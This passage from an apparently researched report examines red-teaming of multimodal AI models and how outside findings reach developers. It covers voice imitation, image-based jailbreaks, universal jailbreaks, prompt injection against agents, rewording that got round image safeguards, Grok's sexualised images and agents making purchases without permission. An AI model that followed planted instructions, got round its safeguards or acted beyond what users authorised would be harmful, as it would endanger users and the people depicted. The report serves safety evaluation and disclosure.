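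| 2 | 30 | Early safety mitigations | Image input and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Improved mitigations | Image output as well |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live audio and video conversations in the iPhone app |

Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases. They tested the model in the app, interacting with it in real time, only in the last phase.

OpenAI's fix for one finding from this campaign, the model's occasional imitation of the user's voice, is well documented. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the imitation created a risk of fraud and impersonation and was also a product flaw, because users expected the assistant's preset voice. OpenAI trained the model on examples in the approved voices, then added a filter that compared the model's output voice with the approved one and ended the conversation if they didn't match.

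In internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it stopped some conversations unnecessarily. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could still imitate a user, in which case the filter stopped the conversation.

OpenAI also published scores for the early and released versions of the model. The share of cases in which the model correctly refused to identify a speaker from their voice rose from 0.83 to 0.98. Its score for answering when it should, for example by naming the speaker of a famous quotation, rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the released model still mishandled about one permitted request in six.

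Another test measured how well GPT-4o handled questions about a speaker's personal traits. The model was supposed to refuse to guess intelligence, which can't be heard in a voice, but to give a cautious answer about an audible trait such as accent. Its score for correct responses rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

These figures are evidence that the model improved between the two versions, but they don't isolate the effect of red-teaming, because OpenAI was changing the model in other ways during those months. The tables also omit sample sizes, so it's hard to know how precise the scores are.

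Much of the testing used synthetic speech. OpenAI took its existing written tests and had software read them aloud, which saved it from building a new collection of recordings. It was frank about the drawbacks:

- The speech software might misread a question, especially one with equations or code, and the resulting error would look like the model's fault.
- Synthetic speakers don't necessarily resemble real users.
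- Graders who read a transcript of the answer will miss sound effects or a change of voice.

OpenAI partly addressed the question of accents by testing the model with 27 voices from a wide range of countries. All of them spoke English, so OpenAI learned little from this about most of the 45 languages its testers knew.

### Patches and partial fixes

Ordinary software flaws can be easier to fix than a model's undesirable behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a software flaw in an application that used AI to process video. An outdated component let an attacker upload a malicious file and potentially reach the service's internal resources. The service's developers installed a secure version of the component and isolated it from the network. The red team could explain exactly why the attack had worked, and the developers could block it.

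The same team also tested a vision-language model, which usually refused requests for help with illegal activities when the testers typed them but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed this to insufficient safety training. OpenAI was worried about the same weakness in GPT-4V in 2023, so it evidently wasn't confined to one company.

A filter that reads text in images might catch many of these requests. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers often don't know which other prompts would produce the same harmful answer, so a fix that blocks the reported example could miss a similar one.

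Microsoft turns red-teaming discoveries into mitigations through what its red team calls a break-fix cycle. Red teamers attack, developers change the model or product, and the red teamers attack again. Microsoft used several rounds of this on its Phi-3 language models. Repetition helps because a fix can introduce new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that teams who attack and defend continuously may do even better.

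They aim to make an attack take more money or effort than it's worth to the attacker, and don't expect the cycle to end with a model that nobody can break. That aim seems realistic for fraud or hacking, where attackers want a return on their effort. It is less reassuring for someone whose picture a user wants to turn into a fake intimate image, since a determined harasser may not care how long it takes.

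Microsoft also divides this work between its red team, which identifies risks, and its product teams, which develop the mitigations. This separation probably makes it easier for the red team to be blunt, but it also means that a finding has to compete with the product team's other work.

### How automated red-teaming works

Repeating a cycle like this by hand is slow, so developers increasingly automate the attacks. In a typical setup, an attacking AI model proposes a test, the target model answers, and a grader scores the answer. The attacking model uses that score to choose its next attempt. Developers may also train the attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks.

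An attacker rewarded only for success may find one trick that works and repeat it with small variations. Developers can therefore also reward attacks that differ from earlier ones in their method or the harm they produce. However, too much weight on variety will produce unusual prompts that don't work.

The grader is another weak point. An attacker rewarded for high scores will look for both real failures and answers that the grader misjudges. Microsoft's team found AI graders good enough for simple tasks such as spotting explicit sexual content, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where it used human experts.

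CSET surveyed 23 tools for this kind of work, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. They ranged from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. Benchmark-style tools run a fixed set of prompts and report a score, which is convenient but limits them to the threats their makers had in mind. Evaluation harnesses provide software for running tests with the team's own data and code, so they can handle a new product or kind of input more easily if the team has programmers.

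More than half of the tools that could run tests had AI graders. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. It seems wise to have people check a sample of the results, but a team that wants this will have to arrange it itself.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025), Google's automated safety scores vary between runs and versions, so its staff review the content that the graders flag. They found that the apparent declines in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or cases that weren't egregious. This review can catch false alarms, but it can't reveal harmful outputs that the graders missed.

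### What 700,000 hours of computing bought

The largest automated effort described in these system cards is OpenAI's search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, a model it released in July 2026. OpenAI reports that the search used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 29 days of computing on a thousand A100s, a type of AI chip.

OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one, and tested the best one it found on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the attack hadn't made it noticeably less capable. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the initial campaign. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the success rate fell to 0%.

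This is unusually good documentation of a finding, a fix and a retest, but it covers only one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The published result also concerns hacking rather than images or speech. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the computing time, if any, it spent on multimodal attacks, so the headline number is poor evidence of how thoroughly anyone had searched for failures involving photos.

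### Voice, images, video and screens in 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards describe outside testing most clearly for voice models and for agents that use computers. Outside red teamers tested the GPT-Live voice models from the start, and OpenAI reports that early findings led it to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The models turned out to follow OpenAI's rules on voice cloning and impersonation by default, a considerable change from GPT-4o, whose behavior in this area had been a surprise two years earlier.

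OpenAI concludes from later rounds of red-teaming that the fixes are robust, but it doesn't publish the red team's results from before and after the fixes. It does compare the new models with their predecessors on fixed tests, and most scores were equal or better. However, in tests based on real users' recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, while its predecessor scored 0.88. The difference wasn't statistically significant and may well be noise, but the figures don't show an improvement in what was one of the three areas OpenAI had singled out.

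OpenAI used real recordings to address the limits of synthetic speech. It drew them from users who had agreed to share their audio, then added synthetic prompts to cover rare cases. It considers the two complementary because real conversations contain more ambiguity and longer histories. But it describes transcribing the recordings before generating the model's response, so it is unclear whether the model received the original voices and background noise.

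Image input receives less attention. The vision sections of the GPT-5.6 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report only a fixed test of prohibited requests that combine text and images, which dates from ChatGPT Agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, gave acceptable answers 97.5 to 99.9% of the time, depending on the category. Neither section describes a red-team finding about images or a change that resulted from one. The ChatGPT Images cards also rely on automated evaluation.

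Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also looked for problems by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the last reply. This can reveal failures that no tester thought to look for. OpenAI left out multimodal conversations, so the replays couldn't reveal such failures with images or voice.

Google DeepMind says that specialist teams outside the group that developed Gemini Omni Flash, a 2026 model that generates and edits video, red-team the model. These teams may still work for Google, so they aren't necessarily outside testers in the sense of the GPT-Live card. Google also uses automated red-teaming and fixed tests. The details can change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for a newer version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, updated in November 2026.

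Agents that use screens have attracted more outside testers, probably because a hijacked agent can spend money or leak files. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes sections on external red-teaming and on a live bug bounty across different products. Both sections concern prompt injection, in which someone hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a web page or document. Anthropic tests separately for users who deliberately direct an agent to do harm with a computer.

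OpenAI attributes its progress on prompt injection to training its models to resist attacks from GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent it built. On OpenAI's own tests of malicious content from third parties, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra.

Those tests also came from GPT-Red, so Astra had trained against a similar opponent. Gray Swan provided a more independent check with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, covering coding and other tools as well as computer use. It estimated that the chance of at least one of 15 attempts succeeding in a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large on both tests, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a fair chance in some scenarios.

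OpenAI's tests of Astra in simulated workplaces allow a comparison between a fix in the instructions and a fix in training. The tasks could all be completed safely, but they also gave the agent chances to do damage, such as making a purchase without permission. A "confirmation policy" in the agent's instructions tells it when to stop and ask the user.

| Unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
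|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The written policy made a very large difference to the older model. It helped Astra less, which was already much more careful without it, probably because OpenAI had trained it to be. Users get the policy by default, so for them the figure fell from 7.4% with the older model to 4.3% with Astra. That improvement is useful, but much smaller than the one measured without the policy.

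### Deciding whether to release

Eventually the company has to decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o when it still mishandled 16% of test questions about personal traits. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that the model did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of gory content, scoring 0.71 against 0.80, and pointed to additional protections for users it believes may be under 18.

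Releasing a model with known weaknesses can be reasonable. The tests concentrate on difficult cases, filters may catch some of the failures, and a delay makes people who would benefit from the product wait for it. Developers can also keep fixing a model after launch. OpenAI planned to run automated red-teaming on GPT-5.6 continuously, and to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks as people reported them.

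OpenAI has a formal procedure for some risks. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the GPT-Live launch under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The group concluded that the voice models on their own couldn't plausibly reach the "High" threshold in any of these areas. But that conclusion has little bearing on whether a voice model encourages emotional reliance or guesses at a stranger's background.

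OpenAI once published a target for a multimodal weakness. It wanted GPT-4V to refuse 100% of a set of prohibited requests when they appeared as screenshots, and reported that the model and its refusal system together did so. The GPT-Live card and the vision sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards give scores without a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what score would have delayed the launch. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits set by someone other than the developer.

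## How do findings made by outsiders reach developers?

OpenAI gave its invited testers a form for recording what they found and had staff to read it. Someone who finds the same failure with an ordinary account has to work out whom to tell, and may never hear back. Outsiders have six main ways to report a finding, and the table describes how each usually works.

| Route | What counts as a valid report | Who answers | How soon | Who checks the fix |
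|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private message to the developer | Whatever the staff who read it accept | Security or support staff, or an automated reply | No fixed time | The developer, and the finder if they try again |
| Bug bounty | A flaw within the published scope | The developer's bounty team | Varies by programme | The developer |
| Academic paper with advance notice | A result that meets the researchers' own criteria | Each developer separately | Before publication, if at all | Usually nobody, unless other researchers repeat the tests |
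| Government institute's report | A failure the institute finds in agreed testing | The developer's safety staff | Often between rounds of testing | The institute, if it gets another round |
| Shared incident database | An event that fits the database's definition of harm | Nobody has to | No fixed time | Nobody |
| Publicity | A story that editors consider sound and newsworthy | The press office | Often before the story appears | Journalists, if they go back |

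People often try several routes for the same finding, and the later ones may work only because the earlier ones didn't.

### Mindgard's two reports to OpenAI

In 2026, Mindgard, a British red-teaming firm, reported two separate problems with ChatGPT's images to OpenAI. Mindgard sells red-teaming, so it has an interest in publicity and perhaps in fixes that fail, but the record of these two reports is fairly detailed.

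The first problem was that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of real people. Mindgard waited almost four weeks before telling OpenAI, then published 22 days later, sooner than the 90 days software security researchers commonly allow. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), Mindgard then altered its prompt and kept getting concerning images. In June, Mindgard showed the BBC a new one.

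The second problem was the innocent-looking prompt that made ChatGPT draw gory and sexualised pictures. Mindgard reported it in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI tried to block the prompt, but they found the block easy to bypass. If they are right, OpenAI may have acted on the report without telling Mindgard, or it may have noticed the problem itself, since Mindgard had adapted a prompt that was already circulating widely.

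OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it. It told the BBC that it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard made further small changes to the prompt and said the revised version still produced concerning content. The BBC understood that OpenAI was continuing to add measures to make the model less likely to respond with images.

Mindgard did the retest itself, and the BBC reported the result without describing a check of its own. Neither the BBC nor Malwarebytes gives the number of attempts before and after OpenAI's changes. The new safeguards may have made the failure much rarer or stopped only people who copied the original wording.

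### What a bug bounty pays for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI's first, in 2023, offered between $200 and $20,000 but excluded reports about the content of the model's answers. According to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a republished news report, the company considered model safety problems a poor fit for a bounty because they aren't individual bugs.

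OpenAI has since relaxed that position, though not by much where pictures are concerned. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts reports on:

- text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent
- other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents
- leaks of the company's proprietary information
- ways of evading account restrictions and bans

Jailbreaks remain out of scope. General bypasses of the content rules are also out of scope unless the researcher can show that they affect safety or abuse. OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for a flaw outside these categories if it leads directly to user harm and the researcher can identify a discrete fix.

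Researchers submit reports to OpenAI through the platform Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams then sort the reports and can pass them between the two programmes. The company's announcement sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't offer finders a chance to test the fix.

It's hard to say whether Mindgard's findings would qualify. A method for making sexualised pictures of a real person leads directly to harm, but Mindgard's rewording suggests there was no discrete remedy. The case for the gory pictures is weaker because they showed invented adults, and OpenAI's rules allow extreme gore in some scientific, historical and artistic contexts.

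OpenAI requires that a reported agent-hijacking attack work at least 50% of the time. A rule like this is reasonable because staff can't do much with a report they can't reproduce, but it excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If an instruction planted on a web page hijacks one agent in ten, and 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks. In July 2026 it turned a bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. To win it, a researcher has to find a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge. Because OpenAI defined the challenge beforehand, there is less room to argue about whether an entry succeeded.

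A similar bounty seems feasible for images. A company could list the kinds of picture it never wants its model to produce and pay for any method that reliably produces them. The list would have to leave out sexual images of children, for the legal reasons already described. So the exclusion of most image failures looks more like a decision about priorities than a limitation of bounties. OpenAI isn't alone in these priorities, as the live bug bounty in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also concerned hijacked agents.

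### White Circle's paper and advance notice

Researchers who write a paper decide for themselves what counts as a failure and can tell the developers before they publish. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) did this in September with *RISE*. They work for White Circle, which sells AI safety services, and tested image generators including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

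The paper's automated method got prohibited pictures from up to 13% of its prompts, with three attempts at each prompt. Human reviewers counted only explicit violations, not borderline ones. That is a stricter standard than many earlier papers used, although the reviewers belonged to the team that wrote the paper.

According to the paper's ethics statement, the team coordinates with affected companies before publication. The statement doesn't give the date OpenAI or Google learned of the findings or either company's reply, and it doesn't mention a fix or a retest.

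The team plans to release its testing software and some of its scoring criteria. It is withholding its successful strategies, the final prompts and the unsafe pictures, which is prudent but means that another laboratory can't rerun the same attacks to see whether the companies have blocked them. The laboratory could use the software to search for new attacks, but finding some wouldn't show whether the old ones still worked.

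Kharlapenko and colleagues tried several older, published attacks on DALL-E 3, and almost none of them produced a picture that met the new standard. OpenAI may have fixed those weaknesses, since the team reports that companies often block prompts that used to work. But the team also found that the automated graders in earlier papers had counted many harmless pictures as successes, so some of the attacks may never have worked as well as their inventors thought. To find out which explanation is right, someone would need the original prompts, the original pictures and the version of the model that produced them.

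A company can still learn a good deal from a paper like this, especially if the researchers share the prompts privately. But nobody has to make sure the problems get fixed. The researchers have already published, and the companies have no obligation to tell readers what they changed.

### Government institutes and incident databases

A government institute that tests by agreement with a developer can more easily reach the right people there. If it tests again, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6, it can check whether a fix has held, which few other outsiders can do. The institute found jailbreaks in every system it tested in 2025, according to the BBC, but it concentrates on hacking and biological weapons, so few image failures are likely to reach developers this way.

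Incident databases record harms that have already happened, mostly for researchers and policymakers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies events involving AI as "incidents" or "hazards" and includes the reasons for each classification.

The monitor has at least two entries on sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers the original wave of images. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) covers what journalists found after the company promised to stop them. Having both entries is useful because someone who read only the first might assume the restrictions had worked.

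An AI model wrote the summaries of both entries, so they need careful reading. The first gives a total of around 3 million non-consensual images. This matches the headline estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but that estimate was based on a sample and covered sexualised images whether or not anyone had consented. Neither summary gives the prompts or the version of Grok, which an engineer would need to reproduce the failure.

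### Grok and the effect of publicity

The Grok failure was public from the start, so nobody had to discover and report it. X had introduced a feature that let users edit a picture with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok then produced 190 sexualised images a minute for 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world had complained by 6 January.

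xAI called the problem isolated and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes. The company later announced that it had taken steps to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

Unusually, journalists then checked. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok complied in its app, in the chatbot interface on X and on its own website, which didn't require an account. The announcement had covered only the Grok account that posts publicly on X.

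Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the larger test, in which nine reporters prompted Grok after X had announced its curbs. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures. Five days later they tried again, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

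The second rate is lower, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if Grok hadn't changed. The reporters also chose their own prompts, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users got such pictures. The test does establish that the announced curbs were far from complete. This is the only one of the three cases in which someone with no safety product to sell checked a fix and published the counts.

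Even Reuters couldn't check the most serious allegation, that Grok had produced sexual images of children. Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that US law has no exception for research or testing with illegal images. If xAI announced that it had fixed that part of the problem, outsiders would largely have to take its word for it.

Coverage continued into the summer. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found fully explicit videos from Grok's video tool, along with deepfakes of well-known women. This shows a failure to remove material, but it doesn't prove that the generator was still producing it, since some of the files could have been old.

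Publicity got a response from xAI, and regulators then responded too. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the European Commission could fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue. AI Forensics, a non-profit group, gathered 20,000 of Grok's images and sent some of them to French regulators. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after the episode peaked.

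But reporting a failure through publicity tends to work only after many people have been harmed. It also depends on what interests editors. A model that gives blind users slightly wrong descriptions of medicine packets could hurt people for years without making the news.

Complaining privately to the platform doesn't necessarily achieve much. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* says the watchdog reported a post to X, which said the post broke no rule. AlgorithmWatch adds that X has blocked its research.

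Companies can also respond to press inquiries by citing their policies. In December 2025, WIRED asked Google and OpenAI about users who were turning photos of women into bikini pictures. Kenya's The Star (2025) reported that Google said it continually updates its tools to reflect its policies. OpenAI said it had loosened some restrictions on adult bodies in non-sexual situations earlier that year, but that it prohibits altering someone's likeness without consent and bans accounts for explicit deepfakes. Bans may deter people, but they happen after the picture has been made, and neither reply gave outsiders a specific change to test.

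### Why software disclosure doesn't transfer neatly

Most of these routes come from software security, where a researcher reports a flaw, the company patches it, and both can repeat the same steps to confirm the fix. With reports about multimodal models, problems arise at several points in this process.

Outside findings can be hard to confirm because the same prompt may fail on one attempt and work on another. In July 2026, Mindgard told Axios that its ChatGPT prompt also made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Axios journalists tried the prompt, but Grok repeatedly refused (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed and supplied a video of the prompt working that weekend.

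Both accounts could well be true. If a prompt works one time in ten, someone who tries it ten times will get only refusals about 35% of the time. A tester needs 29 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, assuming that the attempts are independent and the company hasn't changed anything between them. A developer who tries a reported prompt twice and closes the report may be dismissing a real failure. Similarly, a finder who gets one bad picture in a hundred attempts after a fix shouldn't conclude that the fix was worthless, because the rate may have been 50% before.

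A fix for a model also rarely has a clear scope. After Mindgard's reports, OpenAI had no faulty component to replace, whereas the developers of Microsoft's video application did. OpenAI could block a type of prompt, but someone had to decide which prompts belonged to that type, and Mindgard twice found wordings that the block missed.

People may not even agree that an output is flawed. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, warns in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent output. According to IBTimes UK, Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. A picture that breaks OpenAI's rules could therefore be acceptable to SpaceXAI, which would then have no reason to act on a report about it. Written criteria help, but they don't remove disagreement. When White Circle's annotators judged pictures of violence, hate,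 self-injury and suicide, their agreement scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers also have to decide which companies to tell. A researcher who publishes an attack after one company has fixed the problem may give a working attack to people who use another company's model. Mindgard published an account of its ChatGPT technique on 22 June, about three weeks before Axios reported that the prompt worked on Grok. Axios doesn't say when Mindgard told SpaceXAI about the problem, and SpaceXAI didn't respond to the journalists' request for comment.

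This is a reason to check several companies' models before publishing, but doing so makes the work slower and more expensive. Researchers also have to deal with companies that have different rules and levels of interest. If one company never replies, the researcher has to choose between keeping quiet indefinitely and publishing, which could put that company's users at risk.

Finally, a weakness can come back after it is fixed. Retraining can unintentionally undo a fix, and a filter that worked for one model may not work for the next. The BBC's report concerned GPT-5.4, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the following month. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score for gory content is a reason to try Mindgard's prompt again, though it doesn't show whether the prompt would work on the newer model. Software engineers typically add a reported flaw to the tests they run before every release. The equivalent here would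 be to keep Mindgard's prompt, plus a few dozen variations, and run each one many times.

### The 2025 proposal and what exists now

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues, whose safe-harbour proposal dealt with researchers' legal risk, proposed a three-part remedy for the reporting problem: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and a body to coordinate reports between the companies affected.

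A standard report could settle some of the arguments above. A useful report of Mindgard's second finding would have stated the product and version, the date, the rule that the pictures broke, and the number of attempts and successes. OpenAI and the BBC could then have measured the same rate after OpenAI's change. The disagreement between Mindgard and Axios over Grok would also have been easier to interpret if both had published counts.

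A reporting form doesn't ensure that anyone reads the reports. A broad disclosure programme is meant to address this by committing a company to consider reports of harmful content as well as security flaws, though it needn't pay for every report. The obvious objection is that the company would receive too many, since millions of people use these products and many have got an answer they disliked. It would need staff to pick out the serious reports, and OpenAI's narrow bounty rules are partly a way of avoiding that work. Requiring a minimum number of attempts, rather than a 50% success rate, might keep out flukes while letting in failures that are rare but severe.

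The coordinating body would help most when a weakness affects several companies. A researcher could report once, and the body would tell every developer whose model might be vulnerable. It could also set a common publication date. But more people would have a working attack before anyone had fixed the weakness, and some of them would work for competitors. That risk seems worth taking for most image failures, because the prompts already circulate on social media.

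The programmes companies have built since then cover only part of this. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is broader than its 2023 programme and has a team to sort reports, but it still excludes most content failures. Its biology programme defines success clearly, but it covers only one kind of harm and is open only to researchers OpenAI has accepted. The OECD's monitor makes incidents visible across companies, but only after the harm has occurred and without the technical detail a developer needs. No coordinating body appears in accounts of the Mindgard case, and the firm took its findings to OpenAI and the press itself.

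The largest gap comes after a fix, when somebody should check that it works and report the result. X already sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about hate and terror content. A similar report on Grok's image restrictions could give the failure rate before and after each change, and an outside laboratory could repeat some of the tests. The public would learn more from this than from another announcement of new safeguards.

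## What do published failure rates mean, and can they be compared?

A published failure rate is one count divided by another, and it means little unless the reader knows what each count includes. For example, OpenAI's system cards for its image generators report two tests of the same model that produced different results.

### One image model, two failure rates

Of the 3,112 images in OpenAI's adversarial test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, 685 contained prohibited content. The image filter caught 598 of these, the prompt filter caught another 60, and 27 got past both. Someone could truthfully report the failure rate as 22% (the share of test images that were prohibited), 3.9% (the share of prohibited images that both filters missed) or 0.9% (the share of all test images that were prohibited and would have reached the user).

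In September 2026, OpenAI published a card for Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both versions on a set of adversarial prompts, along with Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Model | Safe image | Prohibited image blocked | Prohibited image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

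Images 2.0 had a failure rate of about 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The second test may have used harder prompts, a different mix of topics, changed filters or a stricter grader, and some of the gap may be chance. The only like-for-like comparison is within the second card, where Sunburst failed less often (1.09%) than its predecessor, Images 2.0 (1.64%). Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% with the 0.9% from the first card would wrongly suggest that Sunburst was slightly worse.

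Even the like-for-like comparison is fairly weak. Sunburst's rate is a third lower than Images 2.0's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two models given the same prompts. It excludes prompts on which both models had the same outcome and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

The results for sexual content show how a large drop can fail this test. Images 2.0 showed a prohibited picture for 2.07% of these prompts and Sunburst, the newer model, for 0.52%, a 75% drop. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 193, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst. If those five failures were on different prompts, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 37.5% of the time.

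Similarly, both versions of Images 2.5 scored 0.00% for extremism, but the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A model with no failures in 39 tries could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. Sunburst may well be safer than Images 2.0, but the test was too small to show that.

Neither card mentions outside red-teamers, so the published rates describe only how the products handled prompts that OpenAI thought of.

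The rates also describe older products. OpenAI has a newer card for Images 2.6, which it released on 4 November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

The 1.09% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many prohibited pictures the company shows people each week, because most users aren't trying to break the rules and OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Applying the rate to 4 billion images a week would give about 44 million prohibited pictures. The true figure is probably much lower, but neither card gives a way to estimate it. Even one failure per million images would mean 4,000 a week.

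### Gray Swan's competition

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan offered $60,000 in prizes to people who could use pictures to get prohibited answers out of six vision-language models. These answers included a guess at a stranger's job from a portrait, a street address worked out from a photo, and dangerous medical instructions. Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, a company article, reports 14,448 confirmed successes in 193,309 turns, or about 7.5%. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.2% to 9.4%.

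A turn is a single message to the model. Dividing the successes by competitors' 41,233 formal submissions, rather than by turns, gives 35%. Neither percentage is the chance that an attack works. Someone who sends nine messages building up to a request and succeeds with the tenth has a 10% success rate by turns, although their only attack worked. Competitors probably submitted mostly conversations that they thought had succeeded, which would make the 35% too high.

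The number of successes is also a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. One leading competitor told Croft that he had achieved every goal with small adjustments to a single template. Blocking that template might have prevented hundreds of the 14,448 successes, or only a few, depending on how many people used something like it.

The table lists these rates alongside OpenAI's and the rate from *RISE*, White Circle's paper on an automated attack against several image generators.

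| Rate | One unit | Who chose the requests | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, Images 2.0 | An image | OpenAI, in advance | A model, by consensus of ten judgements |
| 1.09%, Images 2.5 Sunburst | A prompt | OpenAI, in advance | An automated grader |
| 7.5%, Gray Swan | A message | Competitors, adapting as they went | AI and people |
| 35%, Gray Swan | A submission | Competitors, adapting as they went | AI and people |
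| Up to 13%, White Circle | A prompt, with three attempts | An automated attacker | People |

Ranking these products by their percentages would be a mistake because the tests were too different. The models in Gray Swan's competition took images as input and responded in text, while OpenAI's generated images. Gray Swan's competitors worked for weeks, with prize money on offer and feedback on which attacks had worked, whereas OpenAI did not change its prompts in response to results.

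The definitions of success differed too. OpenAI's grader checked whether a picture broke OpenAI's rules. Gray Swan's judges scored each submission on harmfulness, originality and whether the attack relied on the image, so a harmful answer unrelated to the picture might have counted for little. The judges also had trouble with optical illusions. Misjudging the length of a line could be a safety failure or just a mistake about geometry, and Croft reports that these cases took more judging time than any other category.

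A developer's own rules also affect its score. If two companies' models draw identical pictures, the company with the stricter rules will record more failures.

The rates for Gray Swan's six models are more comparable, since one organiser set the goals and judged the results. But Croft doesn't report whether each model faced the same goals and equally skilled competitors. If the best competitors concentrated on the models that others had failed to break, those models would look weaker than they were.

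Outside tests of image generators can produce far lower safe rates than OpenAI's own tests. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on a benchmark called T2ISafety, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40%. OpenAI reported safe results for about 99% of its own adversarial prompts. The companies' models may differ in safety, but such a large gap reflects differences in prompts and scoring at least as much. To compare the models, someone would have to run them all on the same test.

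### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a fair comparison needs. Most of the team works at Microsoft Research. Their examples come mainly from text models, but the argument applies just as well to images.

They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. These percentages matter to doctors only as estimates of whether future patients will do better on the new drug. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and three years for the old one, the percentages would be estimating different things, and a larger trial wouldn't make them comparable.

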